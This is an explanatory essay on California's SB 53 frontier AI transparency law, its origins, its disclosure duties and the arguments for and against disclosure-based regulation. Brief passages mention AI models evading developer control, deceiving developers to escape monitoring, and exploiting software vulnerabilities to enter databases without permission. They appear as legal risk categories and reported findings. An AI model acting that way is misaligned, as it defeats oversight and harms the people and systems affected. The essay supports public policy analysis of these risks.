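# Mandated disclosure as a source of evidence: the case for transparency-based frontier AI regulation and its critics

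## The working group, the law and the problem they address

Transparency-based regulation of frontier AI requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and manage the models' dangers, but largely lets them choose their methods. California adopted this approach in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Much of the reasoning behind the law comes from a working group of scholars whom Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice when he vetoed a stricter bill. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

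### Frontier models and what their developers know

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data, so that the same model can do tasks as different as writing computer code and summarising contracts. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote for the working group, gives OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025, though newer models have since overtaken both.

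SB 53 defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, which companies can estimate before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether the law covers them. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. The computing threshold is only a rough measure of danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above it at the time, and warned that more efficient training could yield risky models below it. The state's Department of Technology must therefore advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions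 still fit.

The developer of a frontier model knows more about its dangers than anyone outside the company. Nobody programs the model's abilities directly, so finding out what it can do takes testing, and the developer tests first. The developer also holds the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and can watch its own staff use the model before release. Outsiders usually get access later and on worse terms. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who looks for flaws risks a ban or even legal action.

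Much of what the public knew in early 2025 about dangerous capabilities came from the companies' own documents. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for assistance with cyberattacks. SB 53 did not yet oblige either company to publish these findings, and developers published little on many other matters. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on how much they disclose, and they averaged 31% for information about how they reduce risks.

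Legislators who want to write detailed safety rules know much less about AI models than the developers do, a situation economists call an information asymmetry. The developers' own knowledge also has large gaps, because the science of testing AI models is immature.

### The evidence dilemma

This asymmetry matters because government may not have time to wait for independent research. In January 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. They described an "evidence dilemma", and Bommasani and colleagues adopted their account of it word for word. Policymakers will often have to decide "without having a large body of scientific evidence available". If they act early, their measures "might turn out to be ineffective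 or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

The evidence on scams, biased outputs and privacy violations is already clear, so the dilemma does not arise for them. In 2025 the evidence was still partial for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI systems, and experts interpreted it very differently. Some thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

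SB 53 deals with this second group. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
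- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Legislators thus chose harms so severe that a long record of past cases would be a disaster. The evidence has grown since then. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, models have in the past year found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without permission. The report still presents the dilemma as unsolved, because AI changes so quickly that rules can come too early or too late.

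The working group proposed evidence-generating policy, meaning rules intended mainly to produce information for later rules. It described its general approach as "trust but verify", which means relying on developers' expertise while having others check their claims.

### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

The stricter bill was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco carried through the legislature in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models and required developers to hire outside auditors. Before they began training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols, including the means to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost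 of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting. He also said that by covering only the largest models, it could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. In a July 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read this as a demand to address the evidence dilemma.

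On the day of the veto, the governor also asked three people for help with "workable guardrails" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

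The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions in response. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. Several commenters asked how disclosure would lead to accountability, and what incentives would shape the quality of the information disclosed. Much of the later dispute concerns these questions. The final report, published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any particular bill.

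Wiener already had a bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July 2025 he announced amendments that added the disclosure duties. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the working group's recommendations and presented the new duties as turning leading developers' voluntary commitments into law. The legislature then narrowed the bill in several ways, including by dropping a requirement for outside audits from 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

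Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed it in measured terms, writing in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles of their report (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### What SB 53 requires

The law creates five channels of information, but the public can read only two directly. The table follows the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

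| Channel | Who supplies it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publication of material changes within 30 days | Everyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Everyone |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
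| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government |
| Whistleblower reports | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | At any time | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, or people with authority inside the company |

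The other documents depend on the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the developer's internal use of its models. The law specifies these topics but lets each developer decide how to address them, including which tests and thresholds to use.

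Once a company has published its framework, California's frontier AI law requires the company to follow it. Companies could previously drop such promises without legal consequence. The company writes the framework's terms and may later change them, even to loosen them, if it publishes the new version with a justification.

The transparency report covers a single model, and every frontier developer must use it to give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators (testers from outside the company) took part. Many developers already issued a "system card" with each new model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards, and they may put the required information there.

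The summaries of risk from internal use exist because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, for example by evading its developer's controls. Developers submit them through a web portal that California's Office of Emergency Services describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The portal also takes incident reports. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

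Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no physical harm, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar for reporting and note that it may limit what governments learn.

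Employers may not retaliate against whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the transparency law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. California's public records law does not cover whistleblower reports, incident reports or the summaries of internal risk. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual anonymised, aggregated accounts of the whistleblower and incident reports, and citizens will get only these accounts.

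Developers may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

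Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The working group supports a law of this kind on the grounds that disclosure gives policymakers evidence they lack and could not easily gather themselves. A separate argument is that companies behave better when customers, staff, investors and officials can compare them. Critics reply that, without common standards for measurement and reporting, developers will publish standard wording that tells readers little, or self-serving assessments with tests and thresholds that make them look safe. Another objection is that collecting evidence first delays protection people need now.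 Some opponents also think the burden of even these light duties outweighs the benefit.

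## The view that disclosure produces the evidence that policy lacks

Supporters of SB 53 see disclosure first of all as a way for governments to learn. The facts that officials would need for good detailed rules lie inside a handful of companies, so on this view the law should bring them out before it does much else. No single text sets the argument out step by step, but Bommasani and colleagues supply all of its parts:

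1. Frontier developers "possess the most holistic information" about what their models can do and how dangerous they are.
2. Developers have commercial reasons to keep much of this information to themselves.
3. Policymakers who act without it are likely to err, either with measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, or by leaving society unprepared.
4. Companies already produce much of it for their own operations, so publishing it costs them little.
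5. Later rules that draw on it will be better than rules written without it.

Governments should therefore require disclosure now, and use what they learn to decide whether developers need stricter rules.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that thin evidence is a reason to start regulating, though it is usually treated as a reason to wait. They propose rules whose first goal is "producing evidence". Legislators can pass such rules before anyone knows which dangers are real, because the rules cover what developers document and who examines it, whatever the risk. Their 15 proposed objectives include government institutes that evaluate models and a requirement that developers record how much computing power they use and where.

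Twenty scholars, among them Li, Bommasani and Singer, made a similar argument in the journal *Science* in July 2025. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of evidence does not paralyse policymakers. He added that people in other fields have used the demand for more evidence to block regulation.

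Singer and Phillips-Robins called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". In November 2026, Singer and a larger group of co-authors described the law's purpose similarly in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, as easing the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. These statements are not independent, because Bommasani and Singer were the lead writers of the California report and Singer also led the work on *Trust but Verify*. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, Cuéllar, another of its authors, had joined Anthropic, and a third had joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, which comes from outside this group, also argues that regulation should start with structured transparency and build the evidence that future rules need, without halting the technology's development.

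The legislature wrote the argument into SB 53's opening findings, partly in the working group's own words. According to the text in AGORA's archive, legislators saw a need to "track the frontier" of AI research and to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. They found that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. They concluded that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The rest of the law makes reporting mandatory but does not standardise it.

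### What developers know and why they keep it back

The claim that developers know most is strongest for a model's capabilities before release, when outsiders often cannot test it, and weaker for what happens after release. Bommasani and colleagues themselves write that developers alone cannot fully understand such a new technology, especially its harms. Thousands of outside researchers, far more than any company employs, are willing to look for flaws, and they bring experience that a company's staff may lack.

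Developers may also know little about how people use their models. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, where the company can't see how it is used. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers averaged 15% for information about their models' effects once in use, the lowest score of any area. The working group suggested collecting some of this information from the companies that host models, which can count downloads and queries. SB 53 places no requirements on hosts as such, and it requires transparency reports to state a model's intended uses but not how people actually use it.

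Developers have an incentive to stay silent because a company that publishes an alarming test result gets bad press and perhaps a lawsuit or a stricter rule, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals who learn from the finding. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker and a description of training methods can help a competitor.

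Bommasani and colleagues answer that the industry could still become much more open before having to sacrifice anything else of value. Publishing what competitors already know gives away little. A general description of a risk seldom helps attackers, particularly when the same risk is already known from other models, and companies can give more sensitive material to the government in confidence. SB 53 follows this pattern by allowing redactions and sending some reports only to the state.

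The First Amendment restricts compelled speech, so it may also limit what a state can make companies publish. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than if it is highly subjective. A test score fits the first description well, and a company's judgement that a model is safe enough to release fits it less well, but policymakers may want that judgement and the reasoning behind it more than the score.

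### Publishing evidence and creating it

A company that has already tested a model and written up the results for its managers can plausibly publish a summary at little extra cost. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments can lower the cost further by building a good reporting system and not asking for the same facts twice. SB 53 does some of this by accepting existing system cards. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's, the state may also let developers follow the federal rules instead.

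But a disclosure duty that costs little because companies already have the information will only make public what they have chosen to gather, without creating new evidence. If no developer has tested whether its model can evade a certain kind of monitoring, a duty to publish test results will not show whether it can. The term "evidence-generating policy" therefore fits a law that requires tests better than one that only requires developers to publish results.

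SB 53 requires somewhat more than publication. A large developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then follow that description, which should lead a company that did little testing to do more. The incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use may also contain facts that no company would have volunteered. But developers decide which questions their tests address, and the less work the duty requires of them, the less new knowledge it is likely to produce.

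### Who would use the information

Bommasani and colleagues identify three ways in which disclosure helps governments in particular. The most immediate is in buying AI. An agency can't judge whether buying a model, or a service built on one, is prudent without knowing how the developer tested the model.

Governments also use the information to design policy. If published safety practices show that developers already keep a risk acceptably low, a further rule may be unnecessary, and if they reveal a gap, legislators know what a new rule should address. The evidence dilemma mainly concerns this use.

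Finally, disclosure helps regulators enforce the rules. They have few investigators, and knowing how each developer handles safety lets them focus on the companies whose conduct looks worst.

All three uses would be possible even if companies reported only to officials. But the working group held that policy should often prioritize public disclosure, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice a technology's harms, and governments have limited resources to look for them. Publication also lets outsiders challenge a company's claims, and it may lead companies to compete on safety. The group accepted that some information should go to a narrower audience, such as an agency or a certified auditor.

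It also addressed the charge of what some scholars call "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and nothing else changes. It argued that public disclosure makes this less likely, provided that clear standards apply and someone has a concrete plan for analysing the information and basing decisions on it.

### The tobacco and fossil-fuel cases

Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry to show what happens when companies keep their research to themselves. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared from 1950, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year, cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive stated that "doubt is our product". Meanwhile, the companies were privately funding research that confirmed the link.

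The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first federal regulation required each pack to carry a single line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of stronger warnings, and they also fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packs. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

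The energy industry's story is similar. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry association that had commissioned its work, that rising carbon dioxide could warm the planet, melt ice caps and raise sea levels. It considered a 25% rise in carbon dioxide concentration by 2000 realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later made global warming projections that Bommasani and colleagues describe as 63% to 83% accurate, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 an engineer warned a secret task force of the association that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the association published a booklet in which it looked forward to expanding fossil fuel use and played down the danger.

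Both industries hid what they knew, but that does not show that a disclosure law would have revealed it. The tobacco papers came out mainly because courts forced the companies to hand them over. *A framework for developing an evidence-based, comprehensive tobacco control program*, a guide for public health officials, records that the industry did much of its research explicitly intending never to publish it. The first studies of internal tobacco papers appeared in 1995 and drew on leaked files. Most of the documents became public through the settlements of 1998. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* describes how one of these settlements opened depositories in Minnesota and in Guildford, England, to the public for ten years.

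If cigarette makers in the 1950s had faced a duty like SB 53's, each would have had to publish its method for assessing the dangers of smoking, along with summaries of the assessments it made under that method and their results. Some of the damning research would probably have come out. But SB 53's reports cover the risk assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework, so a manufacturer that wanted to hide its most damaging studies could have classed them as something else, or stopped commissioning them.

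The duty would not have covered the companies' strategy papers. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might have covered what they said publicly about uncertainty, but a prosecutor would have had to show that the companies knew it was misleading, and the proof was in their files. An employee protected by a whistleblower law might have supplied that proof.

Litigation also produces different material from disclosure. Courts obtained letters, drafts and plans that their authors never expected outsiders to read. The first broad searches of the resulting archive for *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, returned more than 40,000 results. A disclosure law yields a much shorter document that the company writes for publication. Even the courts did not get everything, since companies still withhold some key papers as legally privileged or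 as trade secrets, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. Trade secrets are also among SB 53's grounds for redaction.

These cases also fit the evidence argument imperfectly, because governments could have learned the essential facts without the companies. Independent scientists had published strong evidence against smoking by the early 1950s, and Bommasani and colleagues report that the oil companies' findings matched academic projections. Disclosure would have helped mainly by making it harder for the companies to claim that the science was unsettled. That is a considerable benefit, but it differs from supplying evidence that nobody else has. Frontier AI fits the argument better, because no university can repeat a test on a model that its developer has not released.

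The cases also cannot show how often companies conceal what they know, since the working group chose two industries already notorious for concealment. It balanced them with three short accounts of successful regulation, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. In all three, government did more than ask for information. Officials evaluate the toxicity of pesticides, building codes set stair heights, and federal law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. These examples support rules based on evidence, but they offer little support for disclosure as a policy by itself.

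### How far AI companies differ from tobacco companies

Some people who commented on the working group's draft thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies. They pointed out that AI companies already publish safety reports, system cards and risk management frameworks. AI companies also organise "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and some release their models' weights. Tobacco and oil companies did nothing comparable, so the commenters judged AI developers more cooperative.

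The final report conceded much of this. It said it was not suggesting that AI developers share those industries' motives or will follow the same path, and acknowledged that many AI companies have called for transparency. But it said only time would show whether the companies' public declarations come with real accountability.

The tobacco industry's history gives some support to this caution. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments, and then quietly evaded them. The example shows that voluntary measures are poor evidence of an industry's candour, but it does not show that AI companies' publications are insincere, and nothing comparable has emerged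 from their files.

The commenters' point also affects how much new evidence a mandate can produce. If the leading developers would have published the same documents anyway, the law adds evidence only from developers that lag behind, from the confidential reports to the state, and from companies that would later have stopped publishing. The last group could matter a good deal, because a company that publishes voluntarily can stop just when its results become alarming, which is when policymakers most need them.

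### What a disclosure is worth

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much a policymaker can gain from disclosure and what the gain depends on. Suppose a serious risk has a 20% chance of being real. If it is real and goes unchecked, society loses 40 units. Under a rule that removes the risk, society loses 10 units whether or not the risk is real.

With no further evidence, the policymaker does better without the rule, because its certain cost of 10 exceeds the expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8. The rule would be worth its cost only if the chance of a real risk were above 10/40, or 25%. With perfect evidence, the policymaker would adopt the rule only when the risk was real, and the expected loss would fall to 0.2 × 10 = 2.

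A company's report falls between these extremes. Let *r* be the probability that it reveals the risk if the risk is real, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. When the report reveals the risk, the policymaker adopts the rule, at a loss of 10. When it reveals nothing, the chance that the risk is real drops below 20%, so the policymaker still doesn't adopt the rule, and the loss is 40 if the risk is real. The expected loss is therefore 0.2 × [10*r* + 40(1 − *r*)] = 8 − 6*r*.

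| Evidence | Expected loss | Gain over no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Report that reveals a real risk 10% of the time | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Report that reveals a real risk 60% of the time | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Perfect evidence | 2 | 6 |

The same legal duty could produce either report in the table, yet one is worth six times as much as the other. If preparing and reading a report costs society 1 unit, only the better one is worth producing. False alarms would reduce its value. If it also raises the alarm in 10% of the cases where there is no real risk, needless rules add 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 to the expected loss, which rises from 4.4 to 5.2.

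A weak report can do harm if policymakers are too reassured when it finds nothing. Suppose now that the chance of a real risk is 30%. Without any evidence, the rule is the better choice, since it costs 10 and the expected loss without it is 12. If a report that reveals a real risk only 10% of the time finds nothing, the chance is still about 28%, and the policymaker should keep the rule. The report is then worth nothing, because the policymaker should keep the rule whatever it finds. A policymaker who drops the rule when the report finds nothing faces an expected loss of 0.3 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 40) = 11.1, which is worse than the loss of 10 from keeping the rule with no report.

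For frontier AI, the value of *r* depends on whether the developer ran tests that could have found the danger and whether it published enough for readers to tell. Bommasani and colleagues ask developers to disclose how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to publish their findings. These details let readers judge how far to trust a reassuring result. SB 53 requires large developers only to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

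### From published facts to better rules

The calculation assumes that a policymaker reads the report, understands it and acts on it. That takes more than generating evidence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, identifies two further steps, synthesising many findings of uneven quality into an account that officials can use and forming a scientific consensus on what the findings show. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet important facts about how people use AI remained scarce.

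Bommasani thought the *International AI Safety Report* already does much of the synthesis. He found no established process for reaching consensus on AI policy, and proposed that NeurIPS build one modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI after he drafted the paper, but he thought its exact function was still unclear.

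SB 53 does only part of what is needed to turn disclosure into better rules. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, and the Department of Technology must consider recent evidence when it advises on the law's definitions. But the law doesn't require any official to study the published frameworks and transparency reports, or to recommend new safety rules based on them. Better rules will follow only if legislators or agencies choose to do that work.

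In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step and write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. The working group had acknowledged the same limit in its own argument for transparency, which Bommasani and colleagues call "a necessary but insufficient condition" for consumers to make informed decisions. The tobacco case had taught them that companies can distort what the public understands even when the evidence is available.

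## The view that disclosure presses companies to behave better

The evidence argument depends on legislators or officials reading what developers publish and acting on it. A separate argument for disclosure could hold even if they never did. Bommasani and colleagues write that once companies publish their safety measures and risk assessments, and outsiders verify them, a company that departs from good practice will stand out and attract scrutiny. Competition would then produce a "race to the top" in safety. If nobody can see what companies do, the companies may instead enter a "race to the bottom", in which each gains by cutting corners.

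They make this claim about disclosure combined with verification, in their discussion of third-party evaluation. SB 53 requires disclosure without verification. They also concede that the effects of transparency are "often difficult to measure as they are diffuse and indirect". Whether disclosure improves companies' behavior therefore depends largely on whether anyone has both the information and a reason to use it.

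### Who could apply the pressure

Customers are the most obvious source of pressure. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one whose developer tests more thoroughly, and the other developer would have to catch up or lose the sale. For this to work, the bank needs reports it can compare, a safer model that does the job about as well, and some reason to care about the danger in question. It also has to know which model it is buying, and Bommasani and colleagues note that a foundation model may power an application without its users' knowledge. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in its September 2025 analysis of the bill that developers' model cards varied so widely in detail that some models could falsely appear safer than others.

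Investors and insurers care about safety to the extent that a disaster would cost the company money. An insurer could read a developer's risk assessment and charge more if the safeguards look weak. Bommasani and colleagues mention insurance as a way to make companies bear costs that would otherwise fall on society, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to carry it. The pressure is also limited because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion caused an accident that did $500 billion of damage, its owners would lose at most a tenth of that amount. Relative to the harm, investors and insurers therefore have the least reason to worry about the largest disasters.

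Employees know whether a company does what it has written, which no one can learn from reading its reports. In 2024 several current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter arguing for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and as Bommasani and colleagues point out, releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not be illegal. SB 53 closes much of this gap by making such a breach illegal for large developers. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

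Staff not covered by the new protection can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill's protection, including the outside red-teamers and auditors who may see a model's worst test results. Staff can also leave a company, and recruits can decline to join it, but this hurts the company only if they are hard to replace.

Few customers have time to read companies' disclosures, so journalists and independent researchers read them instead. They need enough detail to compare companies and, ideally, the freedom to test the models themselves. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for independent testing. SB 53 contains no such protection, so researchers can safely compare companies' reports but may risk a ban if they test a model to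 check a report's accuracy.

A published framework gives courts a standard for judging a developer, since an injured person's lawyer can ask why the developer did less than it promised or less than its rivals do. Bommasani and colleagues expect lawsuits to threaten companies with suspect safety practices most, while companies with sound, independently verified practices could reduce their exposure. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so complying with it does not by itself protect a developer from lawsuits. But a lawsuit for damages needs an identifiable cause and a defendant able to pay, and it usually comes after the harm.

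A court case may punish an offender without fixing the weaknesses that made the offense possible. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of those machines within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but the security flaws his program had exploited remained.

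Disclosure can also create pressure inside the company before outsiders read anything. To publish a framework, managers have to agree on who reviews test results before a release and what result would stop it. Once they have written this down, it is harder to move the threshold after an inconvenient result. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model, and how it makes sure that staff follow the process. At least once a quarter, the developer must also tell its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing, about concerns that staff raise through the anonymous internal channel. This makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know. These requirements do little good if lawyers write the framework and engineers never read it.

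### How a promise becomes a duty

Under the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so what counts as a violation depends on what the company wrote. Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model that passes a test of biological knowledge until it adds a specified safeguard. If it releases such a model without the safeguard, it breaks the law, even though the statute mentions neither the test nor the safeguard. If it then knowingly claims to have followed its framework, it breaks the law again. An employee who works on these risks may report both violations to the Attorney General, who may sue.

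A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a company has a reason to promise cautiously. It can also divide its promises between documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. The law requires Anthropic to comply only with the first document, but its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers statements in both.

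A company has 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework, so it could apparently loosen a promise and release a model before explaining why. But it would still have to explain the change publicly. Anthropic described the law's benefit in similar terms, writing that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

Even the binding part of SB 53 depends heavily on reputation. The penalty is too small to deter large developers much, especially since amendments cut the maximum per violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly committee. If the prospect of a lawsuit deters them, it will mostly be because a state's Attorney General would be publicly accusing them of breaking their word on safety.

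### What silence reveals

A company that gains from looking safe should publish safety information even if no law requires it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that its less safe competitors will also publish under certain conditions. Economists call this "unraveling". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on why it often fails to happen.

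Suppose three firms have safety levels of 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know these three levels but not which firm has which, and each firm earns an amount equal to the safety level that buyers think it has. A firm may publish its level or stay silent, but it can't lie.

If all three stay silent, buyers credit each with the average, 60. The safest firm does better by publishing, because it then earns 90. Buyers now know that the two silent firms have levels of 60 and 30, so they credit each with 45. That gives the middle firm a reason to publish and earn 60. Only the least safe firm is still silent, so buyers can infer that its level is 30.

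Now suppose that publishing costs 20. The safest firm still publishes, since 90 − 20 = 70 is more than the 60 it would earn if all three stayed silent. The middle firm does not, because 60 − 20 = 40 is less than the 45 it earns by staying silent. The least safe firm also earns 45, which is 15 more than it would if buyers knew how safe it was.

| Safety level | Earnings if publishing is free | Earnings if publishing costs 20 | Earnings if the law makes all three publish at a cost of 20 |
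|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 (publishes) | 70 (publishes) | 70 |
| 60 | 60 (publishes) | 45 (silent) | 40 |
| 30 | 30 (silence gives it away) | 45 (silent) | 10 |

Under a mandate, buyers learn what they could not otherwise find out, and firms may also change what they do. Suppose the least safe firm could raise its safety level from 30 to 50 by spending 12. If it stays silent, buyers will not notice the improvement and the 12 is wasted. Publishing voluntarily would not help, because publishing costs 20 and the firm would earn only 50 − 20 = 30, even before subtracting the 12. Under the mandate, the firm has to pay the 20 whether or not it improves. If it does improve, buyers will see this and pay 20 more, so the firm gains 20 − 12 = 8.

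This case for a mandate holds only if publication is costly for the firm. Levin, Peck and Ye give the example of drug makers, who spend heavily to certify that a new drug is safe and effective. When an approved drug turns out to work for another condition, manufacturers often skip the trials for the new use, which suggests that the trials serve more to prove quality to others than to discover it.

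For AI developers, Bommasani and colleagues argue that publication costs little because the companies already have the information. If writing it up were the only cost, then under the theory nearly all developers would publish unprompted, and a mandate would add little. The argument therefore depends on some larger private cost, such as helping rivals or supplying material for lawsuits. Even without such costs, firms may have other reasons to stay silent. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that even a firm with a good product may not publish when products have several qualities and customers want different things.

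### Whether the conditions hold for catastrophic risk

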